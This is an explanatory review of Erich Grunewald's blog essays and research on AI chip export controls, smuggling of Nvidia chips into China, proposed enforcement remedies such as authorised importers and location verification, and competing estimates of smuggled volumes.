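# Erich Grunewald's blog and writing on AI chips, export controls and compute governance

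## The author, the blogs and the chip rules they discuss

Erich Grunewald researches AI hardware policy, mainly AI chips and the US rules that restrict their sale to China. AI chips are the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Since 2023 he has written about how smugglers get round the US rules, how many chips they move and what the US government could do about it.

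Erich Grunewald is a senior researcher in the compute policy group at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. "Compute" here means the computing power available for training and running AI models. According to his IAPS staff page, *Erich Grunewald*, he used to work as a programmer and has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and a master's in interaction design, both from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In an older profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he says he works for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and writes on the forum purely on his own behalf.

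That disclaimer matters because he publishes in several places, and they don't carry the same weight. The personal blog, erichgrunewald.com, is his alone, and he cross-posts some of its essays to the EA Forum and to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He also edits *The Substrate*, a newsletter on AI hardware, security and geopolitics. Reletter's entry for it lists five authors, most of them at IAPS, so a *Substrate* post isn't necessarily by Grunewald. He published the long reports, usually with co-authors, through IAPS and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

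The chip work starts with *AI chip smuggling into China*, an IAPS report in which Grunewald and Aird (2023) examined the prospect of large-scale smuggling and proposed six countermeasures. A shorter CNAS paper (2023), led by Tim Fist, followed within three weeks. More recently, in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Grunewald (2026) argued that gaps in US export policy on memory, a component of finished chips, are helping China catch up.

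| Date | Piece | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, with Michael Aird | IAPS report |
| 24 October 2023 | *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, with Tim Fist | CNAS working paper |
| June 2025 | *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* | CNAS working paper, with IAPS |
| 2 February 2026 | *High-Bandwidth Memory: The Critical Gaps in US Export Controls* | AI Frontiers, an online magazine |

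Grunewald now calls the first of these reports rather outdated and refers readers to the 2025 paper. IAPS's publication list has several more pieces, without dates: a report on whether consumer graphics cards undermine the controls, a primer on chip making in China, a proposal to pay whistleblowers, and a blog post with Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation on funding the agency that enforces the rules. In forum comments, Grunewald defends export controls against people who would rather see the US negotiate with China.

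None of this is known to have appeared first on the personal blog. An essay there on whether the AI boom would collapse treats chips as an input to AI progress and doesn't mention smuggling. Whether the blog also has an essay on export controls is unconfirmed. In 2024, the posts at the top of Grunewald's EA Forum profile were about vegan diets, famine in Somalia, arguments for utilitarianism and the likely number of future effective altruist billionaires. The *Erich Grunewald* entry on Scene Wiki, an index of people who appear on the blog Astral Codex Ten, records a link to an interview on erichgrunewald.com with the composer Corentin Boissier about Romanticism and modernism.

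### Two essays from the personal blog

An "AI winter" is a collapse in interest and funding for AI, as happened from 1974 to 1980 and again from 1987 to 1993. In early 2023, William Eden predicted another in a Twitter thread. Grunewald (2023) responded in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, putting the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. He would count it as a winter only if annual global AI investment fell by at least half.

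Eden based his case on hardware. He thought Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, was exhausted, and he expected the world's available compute to grow at most another hundredfold. Grunewald replied that people had predicted the end of Moore's Law many times, and that chips had kept improving by other means before. For example, when single processor cores stopped getting faster at the old rate around 2005, manufacturers put more cores on each chip.

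His larger point was that the quantity to watch is how much compute a lab can afford to pour into one model. He took as a target 10^35 arithmetic operations, about eleven orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the day had used. That much, he thought, would probably be enough for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Then he made three assumptions:

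- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030, and half as fast afterwards.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 4 to 25 months, a period he lengthened by half for transformers, the design behind today's language models.
- Spending on a training run doubles every 6 to 10 months, up to a ceiling of $10 billion.

The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and 80% by 2045. Between 2023 and 2040, cheaper hardware contributes 1 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, while better algorithms contribute from under 2 to about 10. So the reply to Eden about hardware limits depends mainly on the assumption about algorithms, which is also the vaguest. One reader complained at the time that a range of 4 to 25 months was too wide to be useful, which seems fair.

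Eden had called AI systems too unreliable to be worth much. Grunewald thought the unreliability was partly an illusion, because people watch the newest abilities, which often fail, and forget the older ones that now work. Two years earlier, someone had asked GPT-3 to sort 50 lists of ten single-digit numbers, and it got none right. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of the same length, and it sorted all five correctly. The sample is tiny, but the test is typical of how he argues.

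Investment has grown enormously since, and the worry now is that it will fall from a much higher level. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that customers and investors increasingly doubted whether revenues would ever justify the spending. Grunewald had expected ChatGPT and similar products to be profitable within a year or two. A June 2026 column in The Jakarta Post (2026) described two downturn scenarios, in which investment drops by 4.5% and 6%. The 6% drop would probably cause recessions in the US and Europe, but it is only about an eighth of the fall that Grunewald's definition requires.

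The forecast runs until 2030, and its main weakness may be how it defines an AI winter. Grunewald notes in a footnote that corporate investment in AI seems to have dropped 49% from 2014 to 2015. That was just short of his 50% threshold and only eight years before the essay, yet hardly anyone remembers it as a winter. Given that drop, 5% looks low for the event as he defined it, though it may be about right for what people usually mean by an AI winter. Grunewald later conceded that a 50% fall covers more than a real winter and that he should have said so.

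The other essay, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, December 2023), examines the claim, widespread that year, that talk of AI causing human extinction ("x-risk", for existential risk) draws attention and money away from harms AI already does, such as biased algorithms. People asserted or denied this, but almost nobody checked. Grunewald looked for data and found five kinds, each of which he called weak on its own.

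President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of headlines about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But three of the four roundtables on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit covered subjects close to existential risk, and Grunewald counted that against his own conclusion. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. On Twitter, critics of present-day harms gained followers faster during and after the burst of existential risk coverage than before it.

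Grunewald's most elaborate analysis was of the search data. He built a statistical model in which searches for x-risk and searches for AI in general both affect searches for a third topic, and estimated the effect of x-risk searches separately. When interest in x-risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to tell from zero. He named copyright as the one possible exception among current harms, but his table also shows that interest in "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, with a 95% interval of −0.24 to −0.02, which excludes zero. This effect is small and gives little support to the distraction claim, but he should have included it in the summary.

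Grunewald admitted that the model surely leaves out confounding factors, and that foundations may take longer than a few months to change course. But the data do make a large and immediate diversion of attention or money implausible. By the end he no longer thought the question mattered much. He argued that the two camps disagree about how big the risks are, and that settling this would end the quarrel over distraction. Ryan Carey, a commenter, thought this too generous to some of the critics, who in his view reject existential risk because it doesn't fit a political story about oppression.

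### Why governments can control chips

An AI chip mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, using thousands of small processing units at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The H200 has much the same processor as the H100, but more and faster memory.

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring access to compute. It depends on chips being physical objects that have to be manufactured and shipped, unlike algorithms and trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy and send abroad in minutes. Very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced machines that TSMC uses to print the circuits.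 IAPS compares compute to oil and steel, which were also scarce and concentrated enough for governments to treat as strategic.

In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, decides on licence applications and investigates breaches. The rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with certain US technology, so the US government can forbid the sale to China of a chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip never enters the US.

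### The rules since 2022

The present controls date from 7 October 2022. They blocked Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, and CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022) called them a landmark in US-China relations. The rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to China because they kept most of the processing performance but exchanged data at a speed just under the limit. CNAS reported that by October 2023 Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion of US AI chips that the controls didn't cover.

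BIS closed that gap the same month. It dropped the test for data exchange, added one for performance relative to the chip's area, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries through which chips might pass. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes BIS as explaining that such chips can train frontier models with uses in advanced warfare, from automatic target recognition to cyber attacks. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration required a licence for it in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer.

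In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the much broader AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips. ChinaTalk analyzed the rule with several chip specialists in its *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

The largest loosening came in December 2025, when President Trump decided to approve export licences for certain advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended the decision against former Biden officials. BIS wrote it into a rule in January 2026. Until then, the agency had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. Now it considers applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, if the exporter meets a set of conditions. Nvidia's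 newer B200 is above that limit, and BIS can still refuse any given sale. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) pointed to mixed signals, since members of Congress were discussing in the same month as the rule how to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely through cloud services.

Two attempts to tighten the chip rules followed in the spring. The administration considered a new worldwide framework for chip exports, but seems to have withdrawn it, according to a Substrate post in Reletter's archive. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a batch of export control bills. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop US chips from being diverted to China, was still making its way through Congress.

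Restrictions on the most advanced chips remain in force in late 2026. In October, Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, described them as continuous since 2022, though smugglers have repeatedly got round them. It is unconfirmed whether BIS has since changed the January terms for the H200. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, says Washington could bargain the controls away in a deal with China or enforce them robustly, and expects something in between. The next day, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's advanced chips may have reached China and in what numbers. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) discusses the questions the hearing left unanswered.

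## How banned chips reach China, and the proposed remedies

Many AI chips can reach China even if every sale in the US is lawful, as *How Banned AI Chips End Up in China* (2026), a post in *The Substrate*, explains. A chip designer such as Nvidia sells to a server builder, the server builder to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to the end user, the company that will run the servers. Each seller checks only its own customer. A seller's liability for what happens further along the chain depends on its "knowledge", and it knows less about the chips with each further sale.

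### What a seller has to know

The largest cloud companies can deal directly with the chip designer. Other customers buy servers from a server builder, and smaller ones go through a distributor and sometimes a reseller as well. Smuggling is easiest at the end of a long supply chain, several sales away from the companies with large compliance departments.

A seller's due diligence usually means checking the customer against the government's lists of barred companies, asking who owns it, and getting a signed statement about who will use the servers and where. Most of this is paperwork the customer fills in. A more careful seller also asks whether the customer has a data centre with enough power for the order, and sends someone to inspect it.

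US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. In December 2026, AP's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* reported that members of Congress had made roughly this charge against Jensen Huang. So a seller can't protect itself just by refusing to look. But the post's argument holds for a company three sales away from the end user, which may have very few facts to disregard.

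The civil and criminal standards also differ. BIS can fine a company for shipping without a required licence, even by honest mistake, and the fine can be as much as twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials, for example, illegally shipped $126 million of chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, and BIS fined it $252 million (Fortune, 2026). For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law wilfully. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

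The strict civil standard is of limited use against smuggling because it applies only to shipments that needed a licence. Until November 2026, a US company could sell H100s to most buyers in Thailand or Malaysia without a licence. If the chips then went on to China, BIS had to show that the seller knew they would.

In written testimony to the Senate, Huang denied that Nvidia had ever knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer it expected to pass them on to China, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Two days earlier he had told House members under oath, "I don't dispute that there is smuggling." Both statements can be true, because chips can be smuggled without Nvidia's knowledge. If they are, the post has described the problem correctly.

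### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with smuggling AI servers to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the group diverted at least $510 million of them to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants also allegedly put non-working dummy servers in a warehouse for auditors to count.

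In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, a *Substrate* post from November, Grunewald (2026) names the reported buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He notes that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared those figures could have seen that the order was suspicious. At least two checks seem to have failed: nobody stopped an implausibly large order, and the later audits counted boxes without establishing that they held working servers.

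If the charges are right, though, people inside the seller knew where the servers were going and helped to fool its auditors, which is ordinary insider fraud that existing law covers. A co-founder allegedly knew from the start, so the case doesn't show knowledge being lost along a chain of honest sellers. This makes it weaker evidence for the post's argument than its size suggests. The argument better fits Nvidia's sale of chips to Super Micro, a large and well-known customer that Nvidia had no obvious reason to refuse. Nvidia's own checks may have been lacking too. Dent (2026) wrote in October, in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, that US officials have reportedly found gaps in them.

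### Other cases and other routes

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, fits the pattern in the post more closely. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China physically, which Megaspeed denies. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000.

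After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Grunewald notes that Nvidia hasn't said how many were in those warehouses, and that two of the eight data centre operators it claimed to have visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. There were also visible warning signs. New York Times reporters who went to the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees there.

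Grunewald's other examples are similar. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation; he has pleaded not guilty. Financing documents suggest that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot rents banned servers from a drone distributor, and that the distributor got them from an offshoot of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. In most of these cases, Grunewald writes, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has a clear use for and gets them anyway.

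Some smugglers have bought chips inside the US. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged buyer was a front company in Tampa that called itself a real estate business, and one defendant ran an Alabama firm that supplied the chips. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds shell companies and false paperwork in all four federal cases he compares. These cases only cover smugglers who were caught, and those who weren't may use different methods.

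C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, instead used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data. It identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One runs through Southeast Asia, as in the court cases. In another, Chinese universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly, which is unexpected if one pictures the trade as a long chain of foreign resellers. A remedy aimed only at large data centre orders in Malaysia or Thailand could miss these purchases.

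### How the advice changed

When Grunewald and Aird wrote in 2023, large-scale smuggling was mostly a prospect. They proposed six measures:

- a registry of who owns each chip
- more money for BIS
- stricter due diligence by exporters
- a licence requirement for exports to key third countries
- a programme across government agencies to secure the supply chain
- checks on end users in Southeast Asia

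CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) focused on combining a chip registry with random inspections, so that the government would know where the chips are supposed to be and could check a sample.

The tone had changed by 2025, when *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist) concluded that smuggling was probably already large enough to undermine the controls significantly. The paper included a design for a rule under which the government would be notified of chip exports. This is weaker than requiring permission, and a smuggler with good paperwork could still comply.

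The 2026 post's preferred policy is to let only government-approved companies, or "authorised importers", import AI chips, which it says would "essentially solve" smuggling. Over three years, the advice moved from recording where chips go towards deciding in advance who may have them.

### Authorised importers

Under this policy, sellers would no longer have to guess what their customers' customers will do, because the government would already have examined the company that receives the chips. BIS would need staff to examine companies, and honest buyers would face delays, which could push some of them towards other suppliers.

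Megaspeed is a counterexample. Both it and Aperia were official Nvidia cloud partners, a status Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval. If companies like these can pass one vetting process, they might pass another. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Nvidia earns money on every sale to a partner and the government doesn't. But a company can also start smuggling soon after it is approved. The Florida case poses a different problem, because a front company that buys chips in Alabama isn't importing anything.

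The claim that the policy alone would "essentially solve" the problem therefore looks too strong. It is more plausible if approval is combined with regular checks that the chips are still there.

The US government has since adopted a rule close to the third-country licence that Grunewald and Aird proposed in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers unusually prone to diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the exporter, or whoever transfers the chips, meets reporting requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

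The rule would have caught a sale to OBON or Megaspeed at the point of export, and shipping without a licence is now a breach even if the seller didn't know where the chips would end up. It also covers legal renting like Megaspeed's, because it requires licences for chips going to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres now have to investigate who owns their customers.

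Still, the exemption depends on where a company is based, which is a cruder test than whether anyone has vetted the company. Smugglers can also move to countries that aren't on the list. BIS can add those countries, but presumably only after someone notices the move.

### Inspections, bonds and rewards

Repeated inspections can catch chips that go missing after delivery, and an inspector only needs to check a random sample. If a tenth of a customer's chips are missing and the inspector picks 30 at random from the sales records, the chance that at least one of the 30 is missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The inspector has to switch the machines on and read their serial numbers, because dummy servers would pass a simple count. The visits have to be unannounced, because the customer could otherwise borrow servers for the day.

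The cost of inspections is mostly staff and travel, and BIS is short of money for both. Access is a harder problem, because US officials have no automatic right to enter a data centre in Malaysia. Inspections therefore depend on the host government or on sales contracts that allow them. A customer who has already shipped the chips to China can also stop answering, so BIS learns that something is wrong only after the chips are gone.

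Surety bonds are meant to make diverting chips expensive. The importer pays an insurer for a guarantee, and the insurer pays the government if the chips disappear. The insurer therefore has a reason to investigate customers whom a seller would rather not ask about. But honest buyers pay too, and the bond has to be large if detection is unlikely, so bonds work best where inspections are already effective. If a smuggler earns an extra $10,000 on each chip and the government detects one diversion in four, the expected loss exceeds the gain only when the bond is above $40,000 per chip, which is more than an H100 typically costs.

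IAPS has published a proposal for whistleblower rewards, which address a different failure. People in the supply chain often know about violations that the authorities don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a tip that led to the Applied Materials penalty would have earned $25 million to $76 million, paid out of the fine.

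That makes rewards cheap for the government, apart from the work of sorting good tips from bad ones. But when a reward depends on a fine, the offender must be able to pay the fine. The US can reach the assets of a server builder in California, but a shell company in Bangkok may own only an empty warehouse. So rewards should work better against insiders at large sellers, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, than against small resellers abroad.

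### Location verification

Inspectors can only visit so many places, so there is a lot of interest in verifying chips' locations remotely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates methods based on signal delay as the most promising. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Mainland China is well over 1,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore server that quickly isn't in mainland China.

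A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. Precision is more of a problem near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, and delays in real networks can easily be longer than the time a signal takes to travel that far.

The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer from the approved place. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says a draft of the Chip Security Act left open the problem of such spoofing, and warns that tracking could erode foreign trust in American chips. A chip that never connects to the internet won't answer, though a long silence is a reason to send an inspector. Location checks also don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, since those chips are in an approved place.

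The dispute over whether the technology is ready is partly about incentives. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

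Nvidia already offers customers a tool that monitors their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that prototypes of location verification already run on H100s. It also objects that trade associations want proof at global scale before the technology can be deployed at that scale. The objection is fair, but a prototype that works for a cooperative owner has not yet been tested against smugglers with billions of dollars at stake.

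### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to tell whether someone has diverted them.

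The bill, often described as a mandate for tracking chips, would let the Commerce Department choose the method, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. If the department accepted company statements alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already know how to fake.

Rehman (2026), who notes that she has no legal training, makes two further criticisms in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The act refers only to "periodic" audits, so it doesn't guarantee surprise visits, and its deadlines are long for such a fast-moving field. Her point about audits looks right, and the Super Micro indictment supports it.

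Congress had not passed the bill as of 5 December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always becomes law. It was one of at least four chip bills that lawmakers were pushing in November, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. The Republican chairs of the two House committees that questioned Huang want a law by the end of the year. Foster is planning a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

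## How many chips are smuggled

Researchers can't count smuggled AI chips directly, so they start with the smuggling that has been observed, for example in court cases or sellers' advertisements, and guess what share of the total it represents. That guess usually affects the estimate more than the observed count does.

Grunewald and Fist explain why so little of the smuggling is visible. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and it reportedly can't conduct investigations inside China. Researchers who traced US chips to the Russian army had help from Ukrainian soldiers, who collected Russian military hardware, but nobody in China has a similar reason to gather evidence.

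### The 2023 forecast

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird thought hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. Their evidence was limited and included a news report that vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China could get small numbers of A100s, and a video of someone with four H100s. They didn't expect many more, because Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good.

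They also estimated how many chips determined smugglers could get into China in 2025 if the US did nothing new to stop them. Smugglers could set up many shell companies, each buying about 100 chips a year from Nvidia's distributors, which would bring in perhaps 1,500 chips. Or they could run a few real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and send most of the chips on to China. Two fronts that each bought 8,000 chips a year and diverted 80% of them would move 12,800, close to the 14,000 from their simulation. Their overall estimate was lower, at 5,500 chips with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, partly because they suspected that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks from afar.

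The 2023 estimate was much too low, if later estimates are right. The research institute Epoch AI now puts smuggling in 2025 at about 280,000 chips, which is above the top of the 2023 interval. One reason is that BIS banned the A800 and H800 later in the month the estimate was published, which removed the legal alternative. Another is that sellers accepted far bigger orders, such as Megaspeed's, than the estimate assumed.

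### The CNAS estimate for 2024

More evidence was available by 2025. Journalists had interviewed brokers who sold hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, and Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If the other sellers had as much on average, the total was nearly 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some of the listings may be fake, and use them mainly as evidence that a market exists.

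Their estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result to produce a range. The main calculation multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them, so the authors assumed between 38 and 150 vendors. They assumed the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

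Because the ranges are so wide, the geometric mean is the natural midpoint. It gives about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, or 75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year. The full simulation had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, and the reported range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The simulation also includes between one and ten cloud companies acting as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The authors gave a 75% chance that only the small vendors mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and a 5% chance that the framework was wrong. The cloud fronts therefore mostly raise the upper end of the range.

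The weakest assumption is the number of chips each vendor sells. The news reports collected for the paper suggest an average of about 200 a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of the paper's range. If 75 vendors each sold 200, the total would be 15,000 chips, about a tenth of the median. The paper uses a higher figure because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That seems reasonable, but reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, as the paper acknowledges, and nobody knows how many vendors handle them. The paper also pays more attention to how smuggling could succeed than to how it could fail.

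In one passage, the authors write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Their model supports only the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that smuggling on this scale is more likely than not.

### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and the newer B200 as roughly two and a half H100s. Smugglers have been moving to newer chips, so the computing power they bring in has grown faster than the number of chips.

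The first method starts from allegations in indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips through 2025. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the total, with roughly 141,000 and 111,000 respectively. Epoch AI then discounts the allegations, most of which have not been proved in court. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers went to China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also applies a general discount of about 20% for inaccurate reporting.

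The next step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's central value is 25%. A rough version of the calculation goes like this:

- With the midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed, the 282,000 falls to about 190,000.
- Taking off a fifth leaves about 150,000.
- Dividing by 25% gives about 600,000, not far from the 530,000 that the full simulation gives as its median.

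The estimate would be 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10%, and about 190,000 with a rate of 80%. Nearly all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. (The main text gives the range as 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives it as 10% to 60%.) The analogy may fit poorly here, because two huge cases dominate the list. Large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones, and if most of the large ones have already surfaced, dividing by 25% gives too high a total.

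The second method estimates resale inside China, again by multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor. For 2024, Epoch AI took both inputs from the CNAS paper. For 2025, it widened the range of vendors to between 20 and 200, and allowed for much larger sellers during the months when the US had banned the H20. One such seller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. Some buyers import chips themselves instead of using resellers, so Epoch AI assumes that resellers handle about 82% of the trade and scales up the total. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

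Averaging the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of that interval is higher than for either method alone (180,000 for allegations and 230,000 for resale). It should probably be lower, because averaging narrows a range like this only to the extent that the two methods' errors are unrelated, and a few of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence.

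| Estimate | What it counts | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | chips in 2023 | hundreds | 25 to 5,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird | chips in 2025, if smugglers aimed for large quantities | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | chips in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | chips in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | chips through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.1 million |
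| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two estimates for 2024 are close, at 140,000 and 169,000 chips. The 660,000 figure isn't comparable with either, because it measures computing power accumulated by the end of 2025, not chips smuggled in one year.

The two estimates are close partly because they share inputs. Grunewald and Fist also gave Epoch AI feedback on its study. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk made a third estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which also started from the CNAS figure for 2024. The agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's list of allegations is the most independent check on the CNAS figure, but it depends on the guess about detection.

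Some evidence since April suggests that fewer chips were smuggled, and some suggests more. If Nvidia has accounted for Megaspeed's missing chips, as it says it has, the rough calculation above falls from about 600,000 to about 430,000. But Grunewald cites a press report in which two people who know a former Megaspeed executive say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be half of Epoch AI's central chip count from a single network, though it is unclear how many of those chips are also counted in Megaspeed's purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that analysts put the total at up to 1.5 million chips, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range.

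### A third of China's compute, 3% of the world's

Epoch AI says that the recorded allegations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or produced itself. That puts legal and domestic compute at roughly 1.2 million. The smuggled share of China's total is then the smuggled amount divided by the sum of the two:

- **Low:** 290,000 out of 1.49 million, or 19%
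- **Median:** 660,000 out of 1.86 million, or 35%
- **High:** 1.6 million out of 2.8 million, or 57%

These shares treat the 1.2 million as known, but it is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's total compute at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that includes smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median would be about a quarter of the total. The CNAS paper's median share is lower, at 10% of the AI training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. But that share covers only the compute added in one year, when China could still import H20s legally.

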